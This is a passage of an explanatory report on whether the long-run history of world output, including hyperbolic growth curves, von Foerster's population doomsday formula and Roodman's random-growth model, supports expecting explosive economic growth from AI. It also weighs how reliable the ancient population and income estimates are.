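# Long-run world output history as a prior for explosive economic growth from AI

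## What a hyperbolic growth trend is and what it predicts

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. Estimates going back to 10,000 BCE suggest that its annual growth rate has risen over the millennia as the world economy got larger. This pattern is called hyperbolic growth. Unlike ordinary compound growth, a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which for GWP falls around the middle of this century. Output cannot become infinite, but some forecasters have used the curve as a starting point for judging whether artificial intelligence (AI) could make the economy grow about ten times faster than it does now. They have then moved the forecast earlier or later to account for factors the curve leaves out.

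The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) asks whether it could instead grow by 30% a year, doubling every two or three years. "Explosive growth" means growth in gross world product (GWP) above 30% a year. The United Nations' *World Economic Situation and Prospects as of mid-2026* (UN DESA, 2026) forecasts growth of 2.5% for 2026.

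A prior is a forecast drawn from historical data alone, before considering what is special about the present case. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this an outside view, and recommended using it to check an inside view, which is built from the specifics of the case. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the distinction to the world economy. On his inside view, growth settles at 2.5% a year or less in this century, because the UN expects population growth to slow, income per person in the United States has risen by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820, and the poorer countries that grow faster are catching up with richer ones, which they can do only once. His outside view was a curve fitted to gross world product since 10,000 BCE, and it predicted explosive growth. Roodman suggested that forecasters might learn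 something from the conflict between the two views, but did not argue that the outside view should override the inside one.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth follows the equation

dy/dt = s·y

where y is output, t is time and s is a constant. Dividing both sides by y shows that the growth rate is simply s, however large the economy becomes. The doubling time never changes either. At 2.5% a year it is about 28 years.

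Hyperbolic growth needs one more number, the scale exponent B:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

The growth rate is now s·y^B. If B is zero, growth is again exponential. Any positive B makes the growth rate rise with output. When B is 1, doubling output doubles the growth rate. When B is 0.55, Roodman's preferred estimate for GWP, doubling output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

To see where the infinity comes from, rearrange the equation and integrate it from a starting output y₀:

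y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t

The left side is one divided by a power of output. It falls in a straight line, by s·B every year, and so it must reach zero. At that moment output is infinite. The wait is y₀^(−B)/(s·B) years, and because the current growth rate g equals s·y₀^B, this simplifies to

years left = 1/(B × g)

The size of the economy has dropped out. A forecaster needs only the scale exponent and today's growth rate.

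Take B = 0.55 and the UN's 2.5%. The time left is 1/(0.55 × 0.025), or about 73 years, which puts the explosion date in 2099. Along the way each doubling comes sooner than the one before:

| Output, as a multiple of 2026 | Growth rate per year | Years since 2026 | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0 | 73 |
| 2 | 3.7% | 23 | 50 |
| 4 | 5.4% | 39 | 34 |
| 8 | 7.8% | 50 | 23 |
| 16 | 11.5% | 57 | 16 |
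| 32 | 16.8% | 62 | 11 |
| 64 | 24.6% | 65 | 7 |
| 128 | 36.0% | 68 | 5 |

Growth passes 30% a year about six years before the explosion date, when output is about ninety times its present level. Steady growth of 2.5% a year would multiply output by only six over the full 73 years. So a forecaster can take explosive growth seriously without believing that output will become infinite. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language companion to his paper, interprets the infinity as a sign that the model becomes inaccurate beyond some range. For example, innovations take time to spread, and such delays keep output finite, though it could still become very large.

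The date is sensitive to the starting growth rate. At 3%, the wait is 61 years instead of 73. The date is also much later than Roodman's own median explosion date of 2047, because a curve fitted to all of history need not match today's growth rate.

### The feedback loop behind the curve

The usual explanation for hyperbolic growth is a feedback loop: more ideas raise output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. One person's use of an idea doesn't prevent anyone else from using it, so a single discovery can raise output everywhere. Korotayev gives a population example in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*. Suppose the population rises from 10 million to 100 million in a world where most people live near the limit of what the land can feed. Technology must have improved about tenfold to support them. There are also ten times as many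 potential inventors, so technology now improves at ten times the percentage rate. Since the level of technology is also ten times higher, the yearly improvement is a hundred times larger. The yearly increase in population grows in step, so it is proportional to the square of the population, which is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

Three researchers in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois had found almost exactly that exponent in 1960. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population down. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, supposed that creatures able to communicate might show the reverse, because they can form coalitions against nature that work better with more members. They gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, taking care to leave out any that merely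 repeated another. They then fitted a curve by least squares, the method that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

where N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until the explosion date. The scale exponent is the reciprocal of 0.99, or 1.01. The estimates lay about 7% from the curve on a typical measure of error, and the explosion date came out at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years.

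That decimal falls in mid-November. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the precise date was a joke. Von Foerster and colleagues meant the extrapolation more seriously. They pointed out that it ran only 4% beyond their last data point, and estimated that Charlemagne could have dated doomsday to within 300 years using the population figures of his time, and Napoleon to within 30.

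The formula did well for three decades. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the date, the actual population was higher than the formula predicted. After that, the population quickly fell behind the formula. Shendruk (2026) reports in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, under the formula, the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The formula gives about 205 billion people for the first day of 2026. The actual population in 2026 is 8.3 billion, growing by 0.83% a year, according to INED's *All countries*, which reproduces the UN's medium projection. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for July and projects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092.

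With growth of 0.83% and a scale exponent of 1.01, the time-left formula now puts the explosion 119 years away. Because the growth rate is still falling, the predicted date moves later by more than a year each year.

The slowdown in population growth appeared in the growth rate before it appeared in the totals. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) dates the peak growth rate to 1963, at over 2% a year. The 1960 formula implied only about 1.6% for that year. Population was growing faster than the formula implied, and the resulting surplus hid the slowdown in the totals for another thirty years. GWP could likewise stay close to a hyperbola well after its growth rate has stopped rising.

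The failed prediction is evidence against inferring that a curve that has fitted for two thousand years will hold for another 66. The margin of 5.5 years described how well the data fixed the date if the hyperbola continued, and did not cover the chance that it would end. Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. This is slightly unfair to the 1960 paper, which ended by proposing that average families should shrink to just above two children. It described the control mechanism this would need as extraordinarily difficult, and mentioned legislation and heavy taxes among the suggestions being made at the time. INED now puts the world average at 2.23 children per woman.

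The miss does not show that earlier population growth was not hyperbolic, or that GWP must leave the curve because population did. Output is population multiplied by income per person, so it can keep accelerating after population slows if income per person speeds up enough. But a forecast based on output would also have missed. Korotayev fitted a similar curve to estimates of world output from 1 to 1973 CE, and the match is almost perfect. Its shape corresponds to a scale exponent of 0.5, close to Roodman's 0.55, and its explosion date is 23 July 2005. Nobody made that forecast in advance, since the output estimates appeared only in 2001, but a forecaster who had them in 1973 would have been as wrong as von Foerster despite having a better fit.

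### Two facts in conflict

The history of output supports two opposite expectations. Over the long run, growth has accelerated. Roodman puts gross world product in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, based on 4 million people each living on $400 a year. The earliest doublings probably took millennia. The latest doubling in his series, to $74 trillion, took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

Growth in the frontier economies, the countries with the most advanced technology and highest income per person, has not accelerated like this for a long time. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes growth in their income per person as constant for 150 years. Open Philanthropy, the funder that published Davidson's and Roodman's work and is now called Coefficient Giving, puts the rate at about 2% a year since 1900. It shows no sign of speeding up, and recent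 data suggest that it may be slowing down.

These facts concern different quantities. GWP growth is roughly population growth plus growth in income per person, and the world total also includes countries such as China that have been catching up with the frontier. The conflict appears when we apply the hyperbolic equation to the last century. Growth of 3% a year from 1900 to 2020 multiplies output by about 35. With a scale exponent of 0.55, the equation predicts that such an increase would multiply the growth rate by seven. The 3% is an average over an uneven period, but the growth rate rose by far less than that.

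Forecasters who extrapolate steady growth rely on the recent record, which has much better data, and on the economies with the most advanced technology and highest incomes. Roodman gives a theoretical reason to hesitate. Standard growth models readily produce acceleration once technology and population depend on output, but they produce constant growth only if the modeller assumes it somewhere. The most plausible such assumption is constant population growth, but American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while growth in income per person stayed nearly constant. Without a natural theory of steady growth, Roodman argues, it is hard to rule out that the last two centuries are a temporary departure from acceleration, or a transition to something slower. This argument supports keeping open the possibility that acceleration will resume, but gives no reason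 to expect it on any particular date.

### Four questions to ask of an adjustment

Forecasters handle the conflict by adjusting the prior. They move the predicted explosion later because richer people have fewer children, then earlier because AI may replace human labour. Each adjustment has a plausible reason behind it, but plausible reasons are easy to find, and a forecaster can stop adjusting on reaching an answer they already thought sensible. Four questions help distinguish adjustments based on evidence from those based on preference.

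1. Did anyone measure its mechanism independently of the slowdown it explains? A fall in births appears in birth records whether or not anybody has looked at GWP. A "change of regime" inferred only from the fact that growth stopped rising is the slowdown under another name.

2. Did the forecaster estimate its size or choose it? There can be good evidence that something delays an explosion and none at all on whether the delay is ten years or a hundred.

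3. Would the forecaster have made it had it moved the forecast the other way? Someone who discards ancient data because they are poor, and because they make an explosion look near, should be willing to discard equally poor data that make it look remote.

4. Could any observation have counted against it? Von Foerster's formula does well here, since it gave a population for every year and the totals after the 1990s refuted it. An adjustment under which growth speeds up at some unstated time, once AI is sufficiently advanced, is much harder to catch out.

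## How Roodman's random-growth model is built and fitted

Roodman started from an economic theory in which every input to production is built up from output. He then replaced the theory with a single equation for gross world product (GWP) that includes random variation and is simple enough to fit to a few dozen historical estimates. He wrote the paper in 2020 and posted it on a preprint server in May 2026, with the data still ending in 2019.

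### An economy in which every input depends on output

The theory treats the world economy as one large factory. Its output Y depends on technology A, capital K (machines and buildings), population P, human capital H (skills and education) and natural resources R:

Y = A · K^0.3 · P^0.3 · H^0.3 · R^0.1

This is a Cobb-Douglas function. The exponents on K, P, H and R add to 1, so doubling those four inputs doubles output. Doubling technology as well quadruples it.

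Each input has a stock, y, which changes at the rate

dy/dt = s · A^φ · Y + δ · y

Here s is the share of output that people invest in the input, and δ, a negative number, is the rate at which the stock wears out. The exponent φ describes how the level of technology affects the investment's yield. For investment in technology itself, φ is the research-returns parameter φA, and a negative value means that each advance makes the next one harder.

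To illustrate the theory, Roodman held natural resources constant and chose these values for the other inputs:

| Input | Share of output invested | Yearly loss | Effect of technology on the yield (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 2.5% | 0.1% | −0.5 |
| Capital | 25% | 3% | 0 |
| Population | 20% | 2% | −0.1 |
| Human capital | 4% | 2% | 0.1 |

Most of the investment shares come from world statistics. The 2.5% is roughly what the world spends on research and development. The figure for population is health spending, doubled to allow for food and other necessities. The −0.1 represents parents having fewer children, and educating them more, as technology advances. The negative sign is based on research on birth rates, but the size is arbitrary.

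A worked example in Roodman's companion article shows why such an economy accelerates. The example leaves out depreciation and natural resources. The economy begins with one unit of every input and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, investment raises each input to two units. Doubling the conventional inputs doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. With four times as much to invest, the economy adds four units to each input in the next generation. Each input reaches six, and output reaches 6 × 6, or 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would have doubled in each generation, which is ordinary exponential growth.

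### Why steady growth almost never occurs

Suppose output in the illustrative economy grew at a steady rate g. Investment in capital is a fixed share of output, so it would also grow at g, and the capital stock could grow steadily only at that same rate. The same holds for population and human capital, apart from two small effects of technology that cancel out. Together these three inputs would contribute 0.9g to output growth, so technology would have to contribute the remaining 0.1g.

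Under its own equation, however, technology can grow steadily only at g/(1 − φA). With φA at −0.5, that is 0.67g, far more than the required 0.1g. Output would then grow faster than g, which contradicts the starting assumption. The two rates match only if φA is exactly −9. At any higher value, steady growth is impossible, and the economy either accelerates or shrinks.

A value of −9 would mean that research becomes harder extremely quickly. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues argue that ideas are getting harder to find. Roodman adapted their method, applied it to American data for 1930 to 2015, and got about −3. So in this theory growth can accelerate even while research yields less and less, because the economy has more and more output to spend on it.

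Growth becomes steady again if the modeller sets the growth rates of some inputs independently of output. The economist Robert Solow did this in the 1950s for technology and labour, and his model became the standard one. If technology improves by 1% a year however rich the world is, extra output cannot speed it up, so the feedback loop is broken. Roodman objects that in the very long run every input depends on output. This is hard to dispute for technology and capital but doubtful for population, since births have fallen in rich countries.

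Roodman also simulated the illustrative economy from two starting points, both with a population of 1. When the other inputs started at 0.03117, the economy stayed almost still for centuries and then exploded around 1800. When they started at 0.03107, about 0.3% lower, it decayed towards nothing. The long stillness followed by a sudden rise comes from the equations, but he picked the higher value so that the explosion would come near the industrial revolution, so its date is no evidence for the theory.

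### Reducing the theory to one random equation

A theory with four changing inputs has too many unknowns to estimate from the historical record, and predicting when it will explode requires simulation. Roodman therefore reduced it to a model of gross world product (GWP) alone. He justifies this on the grounds that the inputs that explode all do so at the same moment, and as that moment approaches, each comes to follow a hyperbolic equation with the same exponent.

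This argument is weaker for the millennia before the explosion. For most of history, income per person barely changed, because any extra output went into supporting more people. Explaining that takes at least two quantities, output and population. Roodman acknowledges that an equation with one quantity may fail to reproduce both the long near-stasis and the later take-off.

The equation is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

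The term with s is the hyperbolic growth of the previous section, and B is again the scale exponent. The term with δ covers wear and loss. The last term adds randomness, where dW is a small random step, equally likely to go up or down, and σ sets the size of the steps. A plague or a lost war lowers output, which lowers the growth rate, so one early setback can delay all later growth. In the companion article, Roodman plotted twenty simulated histories that all begin with the actual GWP of 10,000 BCE. One explodes by 3000 BCE, and others still have not by 5000 CE.

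The square root in the random term has no basis in economics. Roodman chose it because it makes the equation solvable. The trick is to track a different quantity:

X = Y^(−B)

Under the simple hyperbolic equation, this quantity falls in a straight line to zero, the point of infinite output. With randomness and wear, it follows

dX = (b·X + c) dt + √(2a·X) dW

where a, b and c are combinations of the original constants. The mathematician William Feller studied this process in 1951, and John Cox, Jonathan Ingersoll and Stephen Ross brought it into finance in 1985, so it carries all their names: the Feller/Cox-Ingersoll-Ross process. Its great convenience is a known formula for the probability of every later value, given the present one and the time between them. The GWP series needs this, because its estimates are 5,000 years apart at the beginning and nine years apart at the end.

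On Roodman's preferred estimates, the new quantity, X, fell from about 0.77 in 10,000 BCE to 0.0021 in 2019. It now falls by about 0.000072 a year on average. At that pace it reaches zero in 28 or 29 years, close to the median explosion date of 2047.

The modeller must also decide what happens at zero, which corresponds to infinite output. With an absorbing boundary, output stays infinite once it gets there, while with a reflecting boundary it returns to finite values. Roodman tried both, and the absorbing version fitted better every time.

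### Fitting by maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood means choosing the constants that make the observed data most probable. For any set of constants, the formula for X gives the probability of each GWP estimate given the previous one. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole series, and a computer searches for the constants that maximize it. Because the oldest estimates are less certain, Roodman gave them about a third of the weight of modern ones.

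The closest earlier attempt was Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Its model, based on the feedback loop between population and technology, predicts that the growth rate of population was proportional to its size for most of history. Kremer estimated the scale exponent by least squares, comparing the predicted growth rate with the actual one over each interval between observations.

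Roodman objects that least squares adds one random error to each interval, however long the interval is. But a shock early in a century changes the size of the economy, and therefore its growth, for the rest of that century. If the assumption holds for five-year intervals, it can't also hold for ten-year ones. Roodman's equation applies shocks continuously, so it treats intervals of every length consistently.

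Roodman compared maximum likelihood with least squares in a Monte Carlo test, which tries both methods on artificial data whose true answer is known. He generated 10,000 histories from his own equation with B set to 0.552. From each he took as many observations as the real series has, with the same relative spacing. The maximum-likelihood estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, against 0.136 for least squares. Least squares also overestimated B by 0.019 on average. The spread of an estimate usually shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so least squares would need roughly seven times as many observations to be as precise.

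Roodman notes that theory guarantees this result, since the artificial histories came from the same equation that maximum likelihood assumes. The test shows that his method extracts more from the data if the equation is right, but it can't show that the equation is right.

### Four fits and four dates

Roodman fitted the equation to four versions of the GWP series. Each begins in either 1 million BCE or 10,000 BCE, and after 1950 uses either every year or only every tenth year plus 2019. The numbers in brackets are standard errors, which measure how far an estimate is likely to be off because the data are few and noisy.

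| Start of series | Data after 1950 | Observations | B | Median explosion date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Annual | 100 | 0.518 (0.028) | 2060 (9 years) |
| 1 million BCE | Ten-yearly | 38 | 0.630 (0.041) | 2041 (7 years) |
| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 97 | 0.429 (0.042) | 2073 (14 years) |
| 10,000 BCE | Ten-yearly | 35 | 0.552 (0.049) | 2047 (8 years) |

Roodman "mildly" prefers the last fit. Its standard error of eight years gives a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. The same fit with annual data has a median of 2073, outside that range, so the choice of data adds uncertainty that the standard error doesn't include.

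Starting the data in 10,000 BCE makes the explosion date later, by 6 years with data at ten-year intervals and by 13 with annual data. Roodman's main reason for starting then is that language, which he dates to 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, changed how ideas spread, so one set of constants may not fit the periods before and after it. He adds that the oldest figures are especially conjectural. The argument about language has support outside the GWP data, but it doesn't explain the exact cut-off, since one of the three estimates he dropped is for 25,000 BCE, well after language appeared.

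Using ten-yearly data matters more, making the date 19 or 26 years earlier. Annual data could bias the estimate of B downward if output tends to return to a trend after booms and recessions. A year of unusually high output would then precede slower growth, and because annual figures exist only for the modern period, when GWP is highest, high GWP would look less favourable to growth than it is. Economists disagree about whether output does return to a trend.

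B did rise when Roodman removed the annual figures, and he takes this as a sign that they had biased it. B may instead have risen because removing them discarded evidence against the hyperbola. Growth stopped accelerating in the second half of the twentieth century, and 70 annual figures are stronger evidence of this than eight figures taken ten years apart. Roodman justified the removal on general grounds, without appealing to the date that results, but the fits alone can't settle which explanation is correct.

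All four dates come much sooner than the 2099 date calculated earlier because the fitted equations start from faster growth. At the GWP of 2019, the preferred equation gives growth of about 7% a year, compared with actual growth of 2.9% that year.

### What the chance of 10⁻⁶⁹ means

On the preferred fit, a world economy starting at its 2019 size has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹ of never exploding. The probability is so small because the economy would have to shrink by a factor of about a million to avoid explosion. Below a certain level of GWP, losses exceed the gains from investment and the economy tends to shrink toward zero. The preferred estimates put that level at about $69 million a year, enough to keep roughly 170,000 people at subsistence.

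The equation allows no other way to avoid an explosion. In particular, growth can't settle at 3% and stay there, because the tendency to grow always rises with output. The 10⁻⁶⁹ figure therefore has no bearing on the disagreement between those who expect acceleration and those who expect steady growth. It assumes that the equation is correct and that its constants equal their best estimates. In a footnote to the companion article, Roodman says his simulations leave out uncertainty about the model's structure, and this figure leaves it out too. If a forecaster gave a 10% chance to the equation being wrong in a way that allowed steady growth, the 10⁻⁶⁹ would be negligible beside that 10%.

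Roodman tested the equation against one alternative, in which growth varies randomly around a constant average rate. The data overwhelmingly rule this out, but few economists would defend a single average rate for all 12,000 years. He did not test a model in which the growth rate rose until the twentieth century and then levelled off.

The fits that start a million years ago make explosive growth unlikely from the starting point. With annual data after 1950, the chance of never exploding is 98%, and 98 of the 99 simulated histories Roodman plotted from this fit decayed. By his figures, GWP in 1 million BCE was about $50 million, below the $77 million needed to escape decay in this fit, so humanity needs luck to escape. With ten-yearly data, the level needed drops to $45 million, just under the starting point, and the chance of never exploding falls to 61%. In the preferred fit, which starts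 from $1.6 billion, the chance of never exploding is about 1 in 6 billion.

Roodman offers two explanations for the 98%. Human survival may really have been improbable, and we find ourselves in the rare history that succeeded because nobody would be around to study the others. Or the model may be substantially incomplete, "which surely it is". The second explanation is better supported. Switching from annual to ten-yearly data after 1950 should barely affect an estimate of our ancestors' prospects a million years ago, yet it changes the answer from 98% to 61%. The model's equation also has only one quantity, so it has no mechanism to hold a small population steady for hundreds of thousands of years, and its simulated histories either take off or die out.

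### How well the equation fits

Roodman checked the fit by finding where each observation falls in the distribution of outcomes that the equation predicts from the previous observation. An observation at the 90th percentile is higher than 90% of those outcomes. If the equation is right, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a high percentile should be no more likely after a high one than after a low one.

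All four fits fail the test for independence. For the preferred fit, a correct equation would produce a pattern this strong less than 1% of the time. The two fits with annual data also fail the test for even spread. The two with data at ten-year intervals pass it, but Roodman warns that this may only be because a smaller sample makes failures harder to detect.

Roodman refitted the equation using only the data before each observation, to see what a forecaster at the time would have predicted. GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predicted distribution, and 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. Observations since 1960 have been low. Growth was faster than the equation predicts during the industrial revolution and slower afterwards, and both departures lasted for generations, which independent random shocks would not produce.

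Simulating forward from 10,000 BCE gives a more favourable result. The actual series then stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, and Roodman calls the model the best statistical representation of world economic history he has seen. But he had fitted the constants to this same series, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

The model's random term also implies shocks that are far too large for the modern economy. Under the formula Roodman chose for convenience, the typical one-year shock, as a fraction of output, is σ·Y^(B/2). On the preferred estimates, this is about 0.5% in 10,000 BCE and 10% in 2019, yet yearly growth in his own data has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% since 1950. Roodman concedes that the formula may misstate how random history was. Because its modern shocks are too large, the fitted model gives too much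 probability to long periods of slow growth. If shocks of 10% a year were normal, a few decades of growth at 3% instead of 7% would be only mildly surprising.

### Converting B into returns to research

The scale exponent summarises the whole feedback loop between output and its inputs. Roodman converts it into an estimate of φA by also assuming that doubling the conventional inputs doubles output, and that technology has no effect, on average, on the yield of investment in those inputs.

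The case where φA is zero shows the connection. A dollar of research then adds the same amount to technology (A) whatever the level of technology. Technology and the conventional inputs each receive a fixed share of output (Y), so in the long run they rise in proportion to each other. Output is their product, so it is proportional to A². The growth rate of technology is the investment in it divided by its stock, which is proportional to Y/A, and so to A²/A = A. The growth rate is therefore proportional to the square root of output, which means the scale exponent is 0.5.

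For other values Roodman derives the approximation

φA ≈ 2B − 1/(2B)

With B = 0.552, the first part is 1.104 and the second is 0.906, so φA is about 0.2. The standard error is 0.18, so the estimate is barely distinguishable from zero. The estimate ranges from −0.31 to 0.47 across the four fits. Roodman concludes that ideas may have become harder to find in the last 50 years, but that there is no clear trend over the longer run.

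This conclusion depends heavily on the theory. The 0.2 is the scale exponent in another form, and nobody has measured research spending or its results in the ancient world. Roodman's −3 is based on actual spending and productivity figures, but only for the United States over 85 years. The formula converts −3 to a scale exponent of about 0.15. Growth would still be hyperbolic, but at today's growth rate the explosion would be at least two centuries away. So the theory allows an explosion when ideas are getting harder to find, but the date depends strongly on how much harder.

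### Physical limits and the meaning of infinity

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. Besides delays in the spread of innovations, he names two things the equations leave out that would matter more as growth accelerated. First, people would change how much they consume and invest as their circumstances changed, while the theory holds investment shares fixed or ties them rigidly to technology. Second, production needs usable energy, which reaches the economy at a limited rate from the sun and the earth's interior.

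The illustrative economy explodes even though its quantity of natural resources is fixed, because resources have an exponent of only 0.1 and the other inputs make up for them. So Roodman changed the simulation to let the economy use resources up. They regenerate by 0.1% of their stock each year, and production destroys an amount equal to 1% of output.

Resources start out plentiful and at first increase slowly, which brings the take-off forward by about a thousand years. Once output surges, it consumes resources much faster than they regenerate, so their stock collapses and output falls to nearly zero. Output falls this far because every input is essential in a Cobb-Douglas function, so if resources reach zero, output does too, however much capital and technology there is.

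This is a demonstration, not a forecast. Roodman chose the two new rates without estimating them, and the simulated people keep depleting resources at the same rate while their economy collapses. He hopes the scenario is unrealistic. It shows that growth can accelerate without output becoming infinite, so the impossibility of infinite output is no reason to dismiss every model of accelerating growth.

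A physical limit on the size of the economy wouldn't necessarily prevent explosive growth either. On the preferred estimates, growth reaches 30% a year when output is about 13 times its 2019 level. Steady growth of 3% would produce the same output in less than a century. So anyone who rules out explosive growth because the planet can't support an economy that large must also expect ordinary growth to stop within about a century. Limits on how fast the economy can expand are a better objection, since mines, power stations and factories take years to build. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, lists physical bottlenecks in production among the key open questions.

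In the companion article, Roodman takes the infinities as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could spike, plunge or do some of each. If the long-run pattern continues, he expects another economic explosion, though a finite one, most plausibly through AI. This view is easier to believe than an explosion date of 2047 but much harder to test, because both a boom and a collapse would be consistent with it. Only continued steady growth would count against it, and Roodman allows that a slowdown could be a century-long pause.

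## Whether the ancient output figures can support the curve

Each early figure in Roodman's GWP series is an estimate of population multiplied by an estimate of output per person. Before about 1500, both are largely guesswork. Errors in them could change the projected explosion date. They could also undermine the claim that growth sped up for thousands of years before the industrial revolution, which is a large part of the reason for expecting it to speed up again.

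### How Roodman built the series

For population since 10,000 BCE, Roodman used Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). He chose it because it has the most estimates for dates before the Common Era. Other long population series rarely differ by more than 30% for the same date. Roodman attributes this agreement to authors copying and adjusting each other's figures, so it is weak evidence that the figures are right.

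For earlier dates, Roodman took three estimates that Edward Deevey published in 1960: 125,000 people in 1 million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. Deevey calculated the figure for 300,000 BCE by multiplying an inhabited area of 85 million square kilometres by an assumed density of 0.012 people per square kilometre. Newer estimates are not clearly better. One paper put the population between 1 million and 500,000 BCE at half a million, but Roodman found that its stated area and density multiply to 9.65 million. When he wrote to the paper's author, they readily assumed that it contained a mistake. Roodman's preferred fit doesn't use Deevey's figures.

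The income figures come mainly from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who put average income per person at $467 a year in 1 CE, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500, and also made estimates for a series of later dates. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, Roodman assumed a subsistence income of $400 a year. Income in this series therefore rises by only about 40% between 10,000 BCE and 1500, and nearly all the growth in output before 1500 comes from population growth.

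### Income filled in from population

The atlas gives population for many dates that have no income estimate. Roodman filled these gaps before 1500 by assuming that, between two dates with known incomes, each 1% rise in population went with the same percentage change in income. In symbols, with P for population and c and k as constants for that gap,

income = c · P^k

Multiplying by population gives output:

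output = c · P^(1+k)

Output then grows at (1 + k) times the growth rate of population. Within a gap, output growth rises only when population growth does, so the filled-in incomes add no independent evidence.

The fourteenth century shows how this rule can create a pattern. The Black Death reduced the population, so the rule also reduces average income, from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, and output falls by more than population. But historians think that average income in Europe rose after the plague, as Roodman points out. The rule alone makes population and income fall together in the series, which could be mistaken for support for a theory in which larger populations are more productive. The error is small here, since $10 is less than 2% of income, but the same rule fills every gap before 1500.

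### Population figures that assume a growth curve

McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for a general audience. He and Jones wrote that they "haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) examined how they arrived at their numbers. For Burma, the only records they cited were a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards, yet their estimates go back to 400 BCE. They also gave figures for the Maghreb before the nineteenth century, though they wrote that there was nothing on which to base calculations for that period.

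Guinnane mainly criticizes economists who use the atlas to compare countries, and some of his objections matter little for the world total. For example, McEvedy and Jones rounded populations above 100 million to the nearest 5 million, but the resulting error is negligible beside the other uncertainties.

A more important problem is that, where they had no evidence for a country, they often gave it the growth rate of one they considered similar. For example, Afghanistan has half of Iran's population at every date before 1900, and for 35% of countries, population grows by an identical percentage between the years 1 and 1000. Errors copied from one country to another add up in the world total instead of partly cancelling out, as independent errors would.

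McEvedy and Jones also used the kind of economy a region had to infer how many people it could support. Roodman then used their population figures to measure the size of the economy. For early dates, his series therefore partly reflects their opinion of ancient economies.

The most direct problem is that McEvedy and Jones already had a curve in mind when they chose their population figures. According to Guinnane, they wanted the figures to reflect a constant growth rate until the late Middle Ages. They defended their estimate for 1 CE, which is 100 million below the one for 1000 CE, by saying that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone agreed on. The demographic historians Caldwell and Schindlmayr called this a dangerous circularity. Because the assumed curve was exponential, McEvedy and Jones did not build a hyperbola into these centuries, but figures chosen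 to show constant growth can't be used to test whether growth was constant.

Maddison's population figures provide little independent confirmation of the atlas, which he said he used extensively for the period before 1500. He changed only 23% of its country figures for 1000 and 40% for 1500. For Africa, he preferred the atlas to earlier sources because it assumed more dynamic growth. Guinnane notes that neither Maddison nor the atlas offered independent evidence about African economies.

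Guinnane told the Long Now Foundation that "econometric analysis of guesses is not going to lead to the truth". He couldn't rerun earlier studies with correct population figures, because nobody has them. But he did rerun one published regression, on whether the arrival of the potato raised population in the Old World. When he removed the African countries whose figures came from dividing up the atlas's regional totals, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

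Guinnane's article appeared in the *Journal of Economic History* in 2023, after Roodman had built his series. The series includes revised incomes for Western Europe from the Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work. Those revisions contained no world totals, so the series is still based on Maddison's own figures from 2010.

### Weights and error tests

Roodman based the lower weights for old data on HYDE, a historical database used in climate modelling. He rejected HYDE's population figures because they mostly interpolate between the estimates he already had, and a model would mistake the interpolated points for new evidence. But he adopted its error ranges. If h is the size of the range as a fraction of the estimate, an observation's weight is

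1/(1 + 2h²)

He also used h to test how much errors could matter. He refitted the equation after dividing every GWP figure by e^h, which shrinks old values much more than recent ones, and again after multiplying by e^h instead.

| Date | HYDE's error range | Weight in the fit | Factor used in the error tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | ±100% | 0.33 | 2.72 |
| 1 CE | ±75% | 0.47 | 2.12 |
| 1700 | ±25% | 0.89 | 1.28 |
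| 1900 | ±5% | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 2000 | ±1% | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The population range for 10,000 BCE runs from zero to twice the estimate, and HYDE gives no probability that the true figure lies within its ranges. The weights also reduce the influence of a biased figure without correcting it.

For a third test, Roodman switched to economist Bradford De Long's 1998 GWP series. De Long had noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He used this relationship to estimate incomes back to 1 million BCE. He also added a quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to account for improvements in the quality and variety of goods that ordinary statistics miss.

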